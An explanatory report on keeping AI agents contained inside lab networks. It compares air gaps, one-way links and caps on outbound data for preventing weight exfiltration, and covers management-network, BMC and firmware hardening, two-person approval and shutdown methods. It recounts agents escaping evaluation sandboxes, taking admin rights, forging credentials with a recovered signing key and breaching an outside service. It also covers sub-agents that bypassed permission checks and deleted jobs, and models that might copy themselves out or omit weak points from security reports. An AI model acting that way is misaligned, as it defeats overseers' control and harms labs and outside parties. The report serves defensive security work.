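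A package mirror can work across such a link if one server outside fetches the files and another inside stores them. An agent that took over the inside server would control a large collection of packages but still have no way out of the network. This is the clearest improvement over the arrangement that failed in July, where taking over the mirror was enough to escape the network.

The main difficulty with a one-way link is ensuring that no other connection exists, since one forgotten maintenance line makes the link pointless. The fiber itself is rarely a concern. A one-way link also doesn't filter incoming content, so a poisoned library, or a web page with hidden instructions for AI agents, passes through like any other file. The draft standard for Level 5 requires the staging area to handle such content.

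Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a one-way link among its network changes. One likely reason is that a lab wants results back. Adding a second link that points outward creates an exit again, and the protection then depends on how much data that link can carry.

### A full air gap

With a full air gap, people have to carry in whatever the network needs. Training on stored data, experiments on a model's internals, and most experiments that agents write and run themselves can continue as before. The gap disrupts work that depends on live websites, another company's online services, or testers elsewhere.

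Several security specialists called for air gaps after the July incident. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture. Sidhu thinks air-gapping is no longer optional for such tests, because agents will look for a flaw in each layer to get to the next. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl said that labs should "definitely" consider it. Both work for firms that sell security, so their views call for some caution, but OpenAI's October findings closely fit Sidhu's reasoning.

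Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI has also called for air-gapped networks. According to ZURB, a design firm, she expects that companies will not spend the money "until they're forced to". In the same article, Heather Ceylan, the security chief of the software company Box, makes the milder recommendation that companies know every exit and close every network route out. A lab that did this would have something close to an air gap, but it would have to keep its list of exits complete. OpenAI's experience suggests that this is difficult even for a company that is looking hard.

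James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali had proposed going further before any of these incidents. *Guillotine* (2025) describes a new kind of hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. They assume that a dangerous model might study the hypervisor, so they want isolation mechanisms beyond the usual ones. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard, which Mickens directs, describes the design as a hardware-enforced, air-gapped chamber with fail-safes similar to the containment structures of a nuclear power plant. Guillotine is a research proposal, but it addresses a limit of air gaps, which confine an agent to a network but not to its own machine.

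Governments already run advanced models on isolated networks. In 2024 Microsoft set up a version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud without internet access, and in 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that an OpenAI reasoning model would run on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for national security research. Isolation is easier in these cases than in an AI lab's own research cluster, because the model is already trained and people mostly ask it questions, whereas agents in a research cluster constantly install software and train new models.

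An air gap depends mainly on people, who have to keep track of every cable and radio and control the drives that cross the boundary. To cross the gap, an agent would have to find a connection that the staff had overlooked or persuade someone to make one.

### What isolation costs

Agents still need packages and data when the network connection is cut or narrowed, and stored copies can meet much of that need. OpenAI's September run, despite how it ended, shows that a lab can design even web search training around an offline copy. The requests that stored copies can't meet are mostly unusual ones, such as for a rare library or a paper published that morning, and each of those has to wait for a person.

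Waiting sets a lab back a lot when agents do much of the work. OpenAI says that its stricter standards have brought great cost and delays to frontier research. The delays included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. All of this came from hardening a network that was still connected, before the October ban. Anthropic's engineers write in *How we contain Claude across products* that Claude now routinely has enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused outright a year earlier, and that the benefits they would lose by not using agents keep growing. But their argument concerns access to internal systems, and a lab could let its agents restart services without giving them a route to the internet.

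Isolation can also give an agent a reason to break out. In May 2026, an OpenAI training task referred to online files that the agent had no permission to access. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible to finish inside the sandbox, and the agent began to look for a way out. Impossible tasks also played a large part in July. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Anthropic's practices for testers require them to confirm that every challenge has a solution. A lab that removes network access must also check that each ordinary research task can be completed with what is inside the sandbox.

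Data still has to get in, and whatever carries it in can also carry data out. If a technician brings in a drive of training data and later takes it out, an agent could have written something to it. The simple remedy is to keep every drive that enters. Published experiments also show that data can leak slowly across an air gap through the kind of emissions that shielded racks are meant to weaken.

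Some specialists doubt that agents require new security methods. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos sees the Hugging Face attack as a failure of containment more than a story about a new kind of attacker, and thinks the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Anthropic's incidents strongly support this view, since checking the connection before the tests would have prevented them. Green's complaint about the unpatched flaw also supports it. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

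The two views are partly compatible, because cutting a connection is one of the old fundamentals, but they differ on whether a lab can keep a connected network secure enough. The evidence from September and October favors the view that it can't, at least for the most capable models. OpenAI knew by then what it was defending against, and its agents still found flaws in nearly every service that remained.

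An air gap would not have prevented everything the agents did in July. Before OpenAI stopped them, they had also gained full administrator access to one of its internal research clusters, which required only the connections between the company's own machines.

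## Capping how much data can leave

A lab that keeps an outgoing connection can still limit how much data leaves the protected network per unit of time. Either hardware or the link itself imposes this fixed limit, called an outbound cap. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while a page of text fills a few kilobytes, so a link can be fast enough to send the model's answers but far too slow to send its weights.

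If the only cable out of a group of machines can carry 100 gigabytes (GB) a day, an agent that controls all of them can send out at most 100 GB a day. This limit holds even if the lab doesn't know which machines the agent has taken over or recognize what it is sending.

### How long a copy would take

The shortest time in which a copy of the weights can leave is their size divided by the cap:

T = S / C

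Here S is the amount of data to move and C is the amount that can leave per day. An ordinary 100-gigabit-per-second datacenter link could move a 3-terabyte (TB) model in four minutes, while a 1-megabit-per-second link would need about nine months.

The lab can't make C as small as it likes, because everything it needs to send out has to fit. By one rough public estimate, OpenAI's models write about 1 TB of text a day, and a frontier model is also about 1 TB. A single capped link that could carry all that text could also carry the whole model out in about a day.

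Later estimates are higher for both daily text output and model size. In July 2025 Google was processing about a quadrillion tokens a month, where a token is a word or part of a word and takes up about two bytes. If Google's models wrote a tenth of those tokens and only read the rest, they produced nearly 7 TB of text a day, or about 700 GB at each of ten datacenters. The fraction written and the number of datacenters are both guesses. If growth continued at the same pace, each datacenter would have produced about 11 TB a day eight months later. Elon Musk has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion weights and that the next Grok will have 6 trillion. Three trillion weights take up 1.5 to 3 TB, depending on how precisely the company stores each number. A reasonable range is therefore 1 to 10 TB of text per datacenter per day, and 1 to 10 TB for a model.

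| Size of the model | Cap of 1 TB a day | Cap of 10 TB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| 10 TB | 10 days | 1 day |

These times assume that the cap equals the average traffic. A real cap would have to be higher to allow for peaks, so the times would be shorter. But a copy at full speed would fill the link and make every customer's request fail for hours, which the company would notice. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can therefore use only a small share of the link. With a tenth of it, a one-day copy takes ten days.

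The longer it takes to copy the weights out, the more chances the lab has to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model in which the lab has a fixed probability p of detecting the copying on any given day. The chance that it goes unnoticed for T days is then (1 − p)^T. If p is 5%, a one-day copy succeeds 95% of the time, a 30-day copy 21% of the time and a 100-day copy less than 1% of the time.

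The fixed probability p is a crude assumption. At a lab that never examines its outgoing traffic, p is close to zero, so a cap only delays the loss. It protects the weights only if copying them takes longer than they remain worth stealing, which is perhaps a year or two for a frontier model.

### Splitting the traffic across sites

A company that serves its model from several datacenters can give each one a lower cap. If a single datacenter sends out all the company's text, say 7 TB a day, a 3 TB model could leave in about ten hours. If ten datacenters each send out 0.7 TB a day, the model would take a little over four days to leave any one of them.

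But every site that runs the model has a complete copy of it, so the lab has ten copies to guard. An attacker who controls all ten sites can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in ten hours again. The limit on an attacker is the sum of the caps at the sites they control, so splitting the traffic helps only if taking over one site doesn't make it easy to take over the next. A shared administrator account or job scheduler could undo most of the benefit.

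### Greenblatt's 2024 proposal

Ryan Greenblatt worked out the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. The post is tentative, and Greenblatt, who isn't a security expert, wrote it in about four hours. He doesn't present the basic idea as new.

The most ambitious cap would keep the total data that ever leaves the servers smaller than the weights. This would prevent even a patient attacker from stealing the weights over the network, whereas a weaker cap only slows the theft. Whether this is possible depends on how much text a model writes over its lifetime, which Greenblatt estimated from the economics of training.

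Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to use a given amount of training compute, a lab trains a model on about 20 tokens for each weight. The lab is unlikely to run its best model on vastly more tokens than it used in training, because that much demand would justify training a better one. Greenblatt put the limit at ten to a hundred times the training tokens and thought the real figure might be much lower. Most of the tokens processed in use are text that the model reads, which doesn't have to leave. Over its lifetime, then, a model might write roughly as many tokens as it has weights. Greenblatt called this ratio the main source of uncertainty and said the outgoing data could be a few orders of magnitude larger than the model.

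The later traffic estimates are at the unfavorable end of that range. A company that outputs 1 TB of text a day sends out as much data in a year as 365 copies of a 1 TB model. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because company-wide traffic includes cheaper models that labs design to run in huge volumes, and Greenblatt expected the scheme to work less well for those. Still, limiting the lifetime total looks infeasible for a popular public service without very strong compression, which leaves limiting the rate.

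The physical part of the proposal has held up better over time. It is meant to work even if an attacker has taken over every computer inside. Splitters on the outgoing optical fiber would send a copy of the light to several independent meters, each counting how much data has left. Some of the meters could come from an unusual manufacturing process, in case the standard chips have a hidden flaw. The meters would have no internet connection, only a screen for staff to read, so an agent could not reset them over a network.

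A meter only counts data, though, and somebody still has to act on the count. Greenblatt therefore also wanted the outgoing cable to be physically unable to carry data faster than a set rate, so that a full copy would take a long time even if the meters and every other restriction failed. This limit is the most clearly enforceable part of the design because, unlike an ordinary network switch, a transmitter built for one slow speed has no faster setting.

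Data can also leave in ways that a byte counter misses, such as through the timing of messages. Greenblatt thought a lab could keep this leakage negligible, but perhaps only by protecting the computers that operate the cable, which weakens the claim that nothing inside has to be trustworthy. Someone could also carry data out on a drive, which would be faster than sending it over any capped link. To prevent this, the proposed building has thick walls and a single entrance, staff work inside in groups of five who watch one another, and guards search everyone on the way out.

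Even when the cap is too high to rule out a copy of the model leaving, the attacker can't easily use the full allowance. Large amounts of fake traffic are easy to notice. The attacker can hide only a small amount of data in real answers, because those answers must still look normal to the people who read them. The lab can also re-run a sample of answers to look for hidden data.

Greenblatt guessed that there was about a 25% chance that the scheme would cheaply ensure that nobody could take the weights without getting past the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defense, even without strong guarantees. The 25% estimate depends heavily on compression.

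### Making the answers smaller

If the outgoing text takes up less space, the lab can lower the cap. Greenblatt's method needs two models, a strong one that the lab wants to protect and a weaker one whose loss it could tolerate. The strong model runs only in an inner datacenter. The weak model runs both there and in an outer datacenter that serves users.

The outer datacenter passes a user's question inward with an identification number. The strong model writes an answer, and a program encodes it using arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for tokens that the weak model considers more likely. A token to which the weak model gives probability q takes about −log₂ q bits, so a token with a 90% probability takes about 0.15 bits and one with a 0.1% probability takes about 10. The outer datacenter then uses its own copy of the weak model to decode the exact answer.

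An uncompressed token takes about 16 bits. Greenblatt thought 100-fold compression was plausible, though he was very uncertain, and it would reduce the average to around 0.1 bits per token. To achieve this, the lab would train the weak model to imitate the strong one, and train the strong one to give shorter and more predictable answers.

Later experiments came closer to tenfold compression when the exact text had to be recoverable. On real conversations between people and chatbots, a small general-purpose model compressed the text to 18% of its original size. Add-ons trained on particular subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, reduced this to 9%, or to 10% when the software had to choose the add-on from the user's question alone.

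Most users don't need an exact wording, so the strong model can also rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before a program encodes it. On mathematics and programming problems, this brought the text down to about 3% of its original size. Writing several answers and keeping the most compressible one helped much less.

The most extreme method resembles the game of twenty questions. A weak model, Claude Haiku, tries a problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The stronger Claude Opus answers them, and Haiku revises. The inner datacenter can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions, so only the ten answers have to cross the link, at one bit each.

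This fixed 23% to 72% of the problems Haiku had got wrong alone on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. On several of the easier tests, Haiku did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so Opus contributed little there. The method is not ready for use, but the inner datacenter could check Haiku's revision and fall back on ordinary compression if it is still wrong.

The table shows what each method would do for a company with 1 TB of text a day and a 1 TB model, if all its text compressed as well as the test material.

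| Method | Size of the text afterward | Shortest time for a copy |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1 day |
| Prediction by a small general model | 18% | 6 days |
| Prediction with add-ons for each subject | 9% | 11 days |
| Brief rewriting, then encoding | 3% | 33 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, where they suffice | 0.06% to 0.4% | 8 months to 4.6 years |

An eleven-day minimum is better than one day because it gives a security team time to investigate an alarm. The method takes extra computing power, since the weak model has to process every answer on both sides of the link. Any filter that reads the text also has to run before encoding or after decoding, because the text isn't readable in between.

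Compression can also help an attacker. Brown and colleagues found that weights can be compressed far more than is usual in practice, which could shorten a theft from months to days in their scenarios. A lab should therefore set S to the size of the smallest copy that would still be useful, which may be much smaller than the file on its own disks.

A very narrow link might also limit what an untrusted model can do through its answers. Suppose a trusted weak model writes all the code and may ask a strong, untrusted model only a few yes-or-no questions. It would probably be very hard for the strong model to get a hidden flaw into the code through those answers. This arrangement gives up part of the strong model's ability, and research on it has only begun.

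### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic announced in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, that it was limiting outgoing data as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stronger set of safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the secure environments that hold model weights. They were among more than 100 new security controls, and Anthropic considered them more experimental than the rest, many of which were established practice elsewhere.

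The limits were not yet low enough to provide the protection the formula implies. Anthropic expected to lower them over time until copying the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had significantly compromised its other systems. It reported that setting a limit had already helped by forcing its engineers to find out how data was flowing out of the company's systems. In the early stages, this knowledge may be as useful as the cap, given how hard OpenAI found it to close every exit in 2026. Anthropic also saw the controls as preparation for moving weights to air-gapped networks, if that became necessary.

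Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists limits on outgoing data first among ten measures that protect weights. It describes them as network-level restrictions that make copying "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The company publishes neither the rate limit nor the time a copy would take, and outsiders can't calculate the time without the rate. "Network-level" could mean a slow physical link or a software setting, so outsiders also can't tell whether the cap would hold against an agent with administrator rights.

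The same report considers the possibility that a model copies its own weights to an outside server. Anthropic counts its weight security as only a weak reason to think this won't happen. It relies more on monitoring, on the lack of signs that the model has hidden goals, and on its view that an escaped copy could do relatively little damage. It also expects that starting the transfer would take a fairly small number of very suspicious actions. With a low cap on outgoing data, the transfer would continue for days or weeks after those actions, giving monitors much more time to catch it.

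In August, Anthropic's public list still had the same ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten, and readers can't tell which six. Redacting weaknesses is reasonable, since an attacker could use them, but it leaves open whether the cap is now low enough to matter.

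ASL-3 also excludes the attackers most like an untrusted agent. Anthropic designed it to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and insiders with little access. It does not cover targeted state operations or what the company calls sophisticated insiders, who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An agent that helps run those systems would fit that description. In the August report, Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

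The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that this is no longer good enough, because Anthropic now has an internal model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and its theft would be extremely bad. He also doubts that Anthropic can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. The public evidence doesn't settle this, but the burden of proof is on Anthropic, which could publish the minimum time needed to copy a model out without revealing how it enforces the limit.

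### The hardware limit in the Level 5 draft

The draft standard for Security Level 5 by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter about the mechanism. It would require the hardware cap on each weight enclave to stop the weights from leaving even if monitoring of traffic volumes and searches for hidden data fail.

The requirement explicitly assumes that the protected models are much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If that isn't true, a lab needs other controls, which the draft doesn't name. The draft also leaves each lab to choose its own limit, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The limit has to make copying the model infeasible "within acceptable time scales", so two labs could meet the requirement with caps that differ a hundredfold.

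A lab can also use the formula to set a daily limit. If it wants copying out a 3 TB model to take at least a year, it can let out at most 8.2 GB a day, or about 0.76 megabits per second. That is slower than an early home broadband connection, but enough for about 4 billion tokens of uncompressed text a day. If a month is long enough, the lab can let out 100 GB a day.

Whether 4 billion tokens are enough depends on who uses the model. A public service would run out almost at once. OpenAI's API alone handled 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. If a tenth of those were output, the daily output was more than 200 times this allowance.

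The draft's assumption is plausible for the network it describes, which serves a lab's own staff and has no outside customers, but much less so for a commercial service. By one informal estimate, about 20 people working on AI safety, together with their coding agents, received 5 GB of model output a week. At that rate, the year-long cap would serve more than 200 people. A large lab has more staff than that, and its agents' output probably grows every month, but tenfold compression would let the same cap serve over 2,000 people.

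A lab can also arrange its work so that less data has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest putting systems that need large volumes of data inside the enclave and combining results there, so that only a summary leaves. In 2024, Greenblatt similarly suggested that researchers work on servers next to the datacenter that holds the weights, with a second cap on the data leaving those servers. If the strong model writes several answers and a program inside picks the best, only that answer has to leave. However, each system moved inside adds software next to the weights, and that software could contain a flaw.

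### What still fits through a slow link

A cap that would keep a 3 TB model from leaving in under a year still lets out about 95 kilobytes per second. At that rate, a 32-byte encryption key leaves in less than a thousandth of a second, and 100 megabytes of source code in about 18 minutes. Some weights are small too, because developers often adapt a model by training a compact add-on, commonly 10 to 200 megabytes, and leaving the original weights unchanged. If the original model is public and only the add-on is secret, the cap would protect the secret for 35 minutes at most.

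**Copying what a model can do.** Someone who collects enough of a strong model's answers can train another model on them, a method called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At 10 kilobytes per exchange, that would be about 160 GB, a small fraction of the size of a large model's weights. Anthropic's August report counts an attack of this kind as successful with only about 10,000 transcripts, provided they measurably improve the other model. At 100 kilobytes each, those transcripts would leave through the year-long cap in about three hours.

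Distillation, which means training another model on the original's answers, usually produces a weaker model than the original, and somebody outside has to do the training. But the outgoing data consists of normal answers, so a limit on volume can't distinguish it from legitimate work. Anthropic's defenses against distillation instead include paraphrasing the text that the model writes between its actions.

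**Harmful messages.** Attacks on outside computers, like the one on Hugging Face, can also be carried out over a slow link. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a UK AI Security Institute test of Mythos 5 and other models with internet access, in which the models acted against real targets in ten of 122 runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Compressing answers doesn't help, because a harmful answer compresses about as well as a harmless one.

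**Misuse inside the building.** Greenblatt's main remaining concern was that an attacker could take over the datacenter and use the model unmonitored, without trying to move it. In Anthropic's February report, the equivalent concern is that a model could start a lasting copy of itself, with fewer safeguards, on the company's own accelerators. Anthropic notes that many employees could notice unexplained use of computing power because it is so valuable, but considers this only a weak protection.

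Anthropic has had an accident with agents that nobody was monitoring. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start more agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. It learned about the agents only because the jobs had disappeared.

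## Keeping management and power controls out of the agent's reach

Most of the limits described so far hold only if the agent has no control over how the cluster is managed. An agent that can delete other people's jobs, as one did on Anthropic's cluster, has some of that control. With enough of it, an agent could edit a firewall's rules, raise the outbound cap in an ordinary network switch's settings, or add a key to the list accepted by a machine that runs only signed code.

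A few limits, such as a missing cable or a transmitter built for one slow speed, have no settings to change. For every other limit, the lab has to know who can change it and from which machines.

OpenAI reports that during the July incident, agents became administrators of an internal research cluster and then created public load balancers, which accept traffic from outside and pass it to internal machines. This may have exposed part of the research infrastructure to the internet. The agents' new credentials let them open a path through the network boundary without having to find a flaw in it.

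### The computer inside every server

A typical server has a second, much smaller computer on its motherboard, called the baseboard management controller (BMC). According to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026), administrators use it to switch the server on and off, open a remote console, change the hardware configuration and update firmware, the low-level software that starts before the operating system. They can do all of this even when the operating system isn't working. Without BMCs, a datacenter with thousands of servers would constantly need technicians to do this work in person.

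The BMCs connect to the management network, which Guo and Tomlinson put in the same zone as the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines.

An agent with administrator rights over the scheduler could start extra copies of itself, take accelerators away from other work or stop the jobs that monitor it. Rights over the BMCs would give it more control. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) warned that attackers can use a BMC to disable the checks a server makes on its own software at startup, alter data on attached disks, and spread malicious software or disruptive commands across the network. In a lab, the attached disks might hold training data or logs.

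An intruder in the BMC may survive a reinstall of the operating system, and security software on the host may not detect the intrusion. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration with NVIDIA of how an infrastructure attack could affect a model and its reasoning without the usual security tools detecting it. Garland's company, Eclypsium, sells protection against such attacks.

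BMCs are often poorly maintained. InfoQ reports that thousands of business servers may be vulnerable, partly through weaknesses that researchers described in 2013. It also warns that neither the infrastructure team nor the security team may take responsibility for BMC security. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, found that organizations often overlook strong passwords, firmware updates and network separation for BMCs. These warnings are about organizations in general, and AI labs may do better. But a large GPU cluster can have thousands of BMCs on a shared network, so compromising one weak controller could give access to many others.

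### A separate network for administrators

NSA's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) compares two ways to separate management traffic from other traffic. With physical separation, every network device has an extra port used only for management. These ports connect to a separate network with its own switches and cables, and administrators' computers connect only to that network. With virtual separation, both kinds of traffic share the same switches and cables, and settings on the equipment keep them apart. NSA considers physical separation the most secure design but notes that it can be expensive.

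The difference between physical and virtual separation is especially large for an untrusted agent, because virtual separation is a setting on the switches, and an agent that took over a switch might be able to remove it. The 2023 guidance on BMCs still recommends virtual separation, probably because it has to suit organizations with ordinary budgets. But a second set of switches would be a small part of the cost of an AI cluster.

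Services that both networks use can undo the separation. NSA warns that a shared login or logging service gives an attacker a way to move from one network to the other. The services in which OpenAI's agents found flaws in October included ones for storing logs and checking identities.

Each server is also a possible bridge, because its BMC and host share a motherboard. On many servers, the host's operating system can send commands to the BMC without using a network. Tracing the management cables won't reveal this internal connection, so a lab also has to check what the BMC accepts from the host.

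### A firewall on the network card

A smart network card can keep a firewall working after an agent has taken over the host, because the card has its own processor, memory and software. The card applies the firewall rules to all traffic through its connection and can take its settings only from the management network. An agent with full rights on the host can still send any traffic to the card, but the card drops whatever the rules forbid.

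Cloud companies already use such cards to keep control of servers that they rent to customers they don't trust. A lab that doesn't trust its agents is in a similar position. *Microsoft shows off custom silicon keeping Azure on lockdown* describes how Microsoft's cloud moves control, networking and storage functions onto the cards.

The card is still a computer, and its software can have flaws. Some cards also accept settings from the host unless the lab turns this off. The lab can test for this by logging in to the host as an administrator and trying to change one of the card's rules.

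The card can filter only the traffic that goes through it. Guo and Tomlinson describe separate high-speed links that connect accelerators within a rack and across racks. If those links bypass the card, an agent could use them to reach other machines.

### Firmware that the hardware checks

An agent that replaced the firmware on a BMC or network card could remain there after the lab reinstalled everything else. To prevent this, a machine needs a root of trust, a small piece of hardware whose keys and checks the other security features rely on.

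The root of trust is among the first things to start when the machine gets power, and its first instructions are fixed in the chip. It computes a fingerprint of the next piece of firmware and checks that the manufacturer or owner has signed it. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and can check the piece after it in the same way. The root of trust can also reject old versions, which may carry a valid signature but have known flaws.

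Caliptra is an open design that chipmakers can build into processors, accelerators and other datacenter chips. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established it in 2022, according to Bryankel's Microsoft post *Caliptra 2.1* (2025). The first version could identify a chip and report which firmware had started, but other parts of the chip had to act on the result. Version 2.1 adds a fuller system that also handles secure updates and recovery. A lab therefore needs to know how its chips use Caliptra, because refusing to run bad firmware is much more useful than only recording it.

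CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification assumes that an attacker seeking the most valuable secrets already controls all the changeable software on the chip, which is a good match for an agent that has taken over a machine. It excludes attacks that open up the chip. According to the specification, someone with physical access can also easily defeat updates and recovery, but both gaps matter more for defending against spies than against agents.

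**OpenTitan** is an open design for a complete root-of-trust chip. In March 2026, Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* that the chip was shipping in Chromebooks and that Google expected to deploy it in its datacenters later that year. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, reports in *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* that it tested the hardware together with the design teams, which led to several improvements. Anyone can inspect the designs of Caliptra and OpenTitan, but this doesn't prove that a particular chip matches its design.

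Signed firmware doesn't stop an agent with a valid password for the baseboard management controller (BMC) from restarting the server. The BMC is also a target because of its special connections to the processor, so Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* introduced Hydra, a hardened BMC.

The firmware signing key needs at least as much protection as the firmware. In July, OpenAI's agents recovered a signing key for the internal package service and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. An agent with a firmware signing key could sign its own firmware, and the root of trust would accept it. OpenTitan lets a machine's owner take full control of firmware updates, so the owner no longer depends on another company's signature but has to guard the key.

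A lab can test this protection by trying to install unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to run this test on a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery.

### Approval by two people

The Level 5 draft requires two authorized people to approve certain commands, especially those involving the most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must have the highest clearance. Each lab decides which other commands need two approvers, so a lab could follow the draft and still let a single administrator change a firewall.

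Thiergart and colleagues allow labs to enforce the rule in different ways. A lab can split a cryptographic key between two people, so that neither can authorize the command alone, or it can use approval software that waits for a second person to agree. The split key enforces the rule more reliably, because an agent that took over the approval software might be able to record an approval that nobody gave. With either method, the approvers could still agree to a harmful change that an agent had described as routine.

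Two-person approval also takes time, and the draft repeats NIST's caution that organizations should consider the risk of delay where safety depends on an immediate response. A lab could therefore let one person stop an agent but require two to restart it or loosen its limits. Stopping an agent needlessly loses some work, which is less serious than the risk of putting a dangerous agent back online.

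### Ending jobs, cutting links and cutting power

A lab can stop an agent at several levels. The speeds in the table are rough expectations based on how each method works.

| Method | Speed | What it relies on | Damage to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the job in software | Usually seconds | The scheduler, the host and a complete list of the agent's jobs | Little |
| Cutting a network link | Immediate for traffic on that link | Knowing all the other links | Interrupts everything that uses the link |
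| Cutting power remotely | Seconds | The management network and the BMC or power equipment | Stops everything on the affected machines |
| Opening a breaker by hand | Minutes if staff are on site | A person with access to the right circuit | Stops everything on the circuit |

Ending the job is the first choice, and it is enough when an agent has made a mistake. It is least reliable against an agent that controls the scheduler, which is the kind the lab most needs to stop, because that agent could restart the job or show it as finished while it keeps running.

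Cutting a network link contains an agent but leaves its code running, and the effect depends on which link the lab cuts. If the lab disconnects the accelerators that hold the model from the machines where its code runs, the model can no longer send commands, but programs it has already started will continue. Staff can cut a link by changing a switch setting, which an agent might reverse, or by unplugging a cable, which it can't reconnect.

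A server can't compute without power, but the command to switch it off usually travels over the management network. NSA points out that the BMC keeps working when the server is shut down, so whoever controls the BMC can switch the server back on. Opening a breaker by hand avoids this problem. Neither method affects copies of the model in other buildings.

Computers also control power and cooling equipment. Guo and Tomlinson note that an attack on these systems could stop a datacenter's work. An agent that controlled them might also be able to interfere with a shutdown.

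The damage from a power cut depends on how often the lab saves its work. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 accelerators and saves its state every hour. A cut at a random moment loses half an hour of progress on average, or 5,000 accelerator-hours. This is expensive but far from ruinous, and labs need to recover from sudden stops anyway. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI datacenters fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run that has lasted for weeks. The recovery methods they recommend should also reduce the losses from an emergency stop.

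Guillotine, the research proposal for a containment chamber, suggests more drastic measures, such as using electromechanical devices to disconnect the network cables or flooding the datacenter to shut it down permanently. Some proposed chips would stop without any command once a license expired.

### Deciding to stop

OpenAI could have stopped its agents much earlier. On June 27, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an evaluation in which agents were misusing the package service. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

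Even after OpenAI decided to act, stopping everything took more than a week. It ended the active evaluations shortly after investigating an alert on July 19, and the next day it blocked that evaluation from running at all. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models involved. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives, and on July 29 it shut down a little-used version it had since found. The delay had little to do with how fast a computer can end a job, because a lab has to know where every copy of a model is running before it can stop them all.

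OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by the type of work, agent or task. Monitors that read the models' reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, who can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page quickly.

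These rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which might have changed the decision on June 27. If the notification and the investigation each took the full 30 minutes, an agent would have an hour to act. A response within an hour would have been fast enough in July, because OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It might be too slow for an agent that already had administrator rights. The halting tools are also software, so they need to run somewhere the agents can't reach.

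### When agents run the infrastructure

Labs have good reasons to let agents work on these systems. If hardware fails every day, an agent that notices and restarts a bad server overnight can save a lot of expensive computing time. Thiergart and colleagues expect models to handle critical security engineering, and warn that attackers may plant text in code to fool models that review it.

OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test the defenses of its research environments regularly, and it wants to make the testing continuous. The October search for exits suggests that such testing can be very effective. However, the testing also gives the model a detailed picture of the lab's weak points, and a model working against the lab could leave a weak point out of its report.

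One compromise is to let agents propose changes and have people approve them. The NSA recommends that organizations keep a history of changes to the management network and specify, by job title, who must approve each change and who carries it out. But if agents propose hundreds of changes a day, the approvers will probably stop reading them closely. Limits that rarely need to change, such as the absence of a cable, are easier to protect because a request to alter one stands out.

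Agents can also do some of this work without any control over the machines. Monitoring training runs, which OpenAI's agents do well, mostly requires readings such as error counts, temperatures and power use. A lab can copy those readings out of the management network without giving the agents a login to that network.

Restarting a failed server is harder to do safely because it requires an inbound command. A small service that could only restart servers would be much safer than a login to the BMCs. But agents could reach that service, and it would have access to every controller, which would make it much like the package service that failed in July.

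## Keeping records that the agent cannot alter

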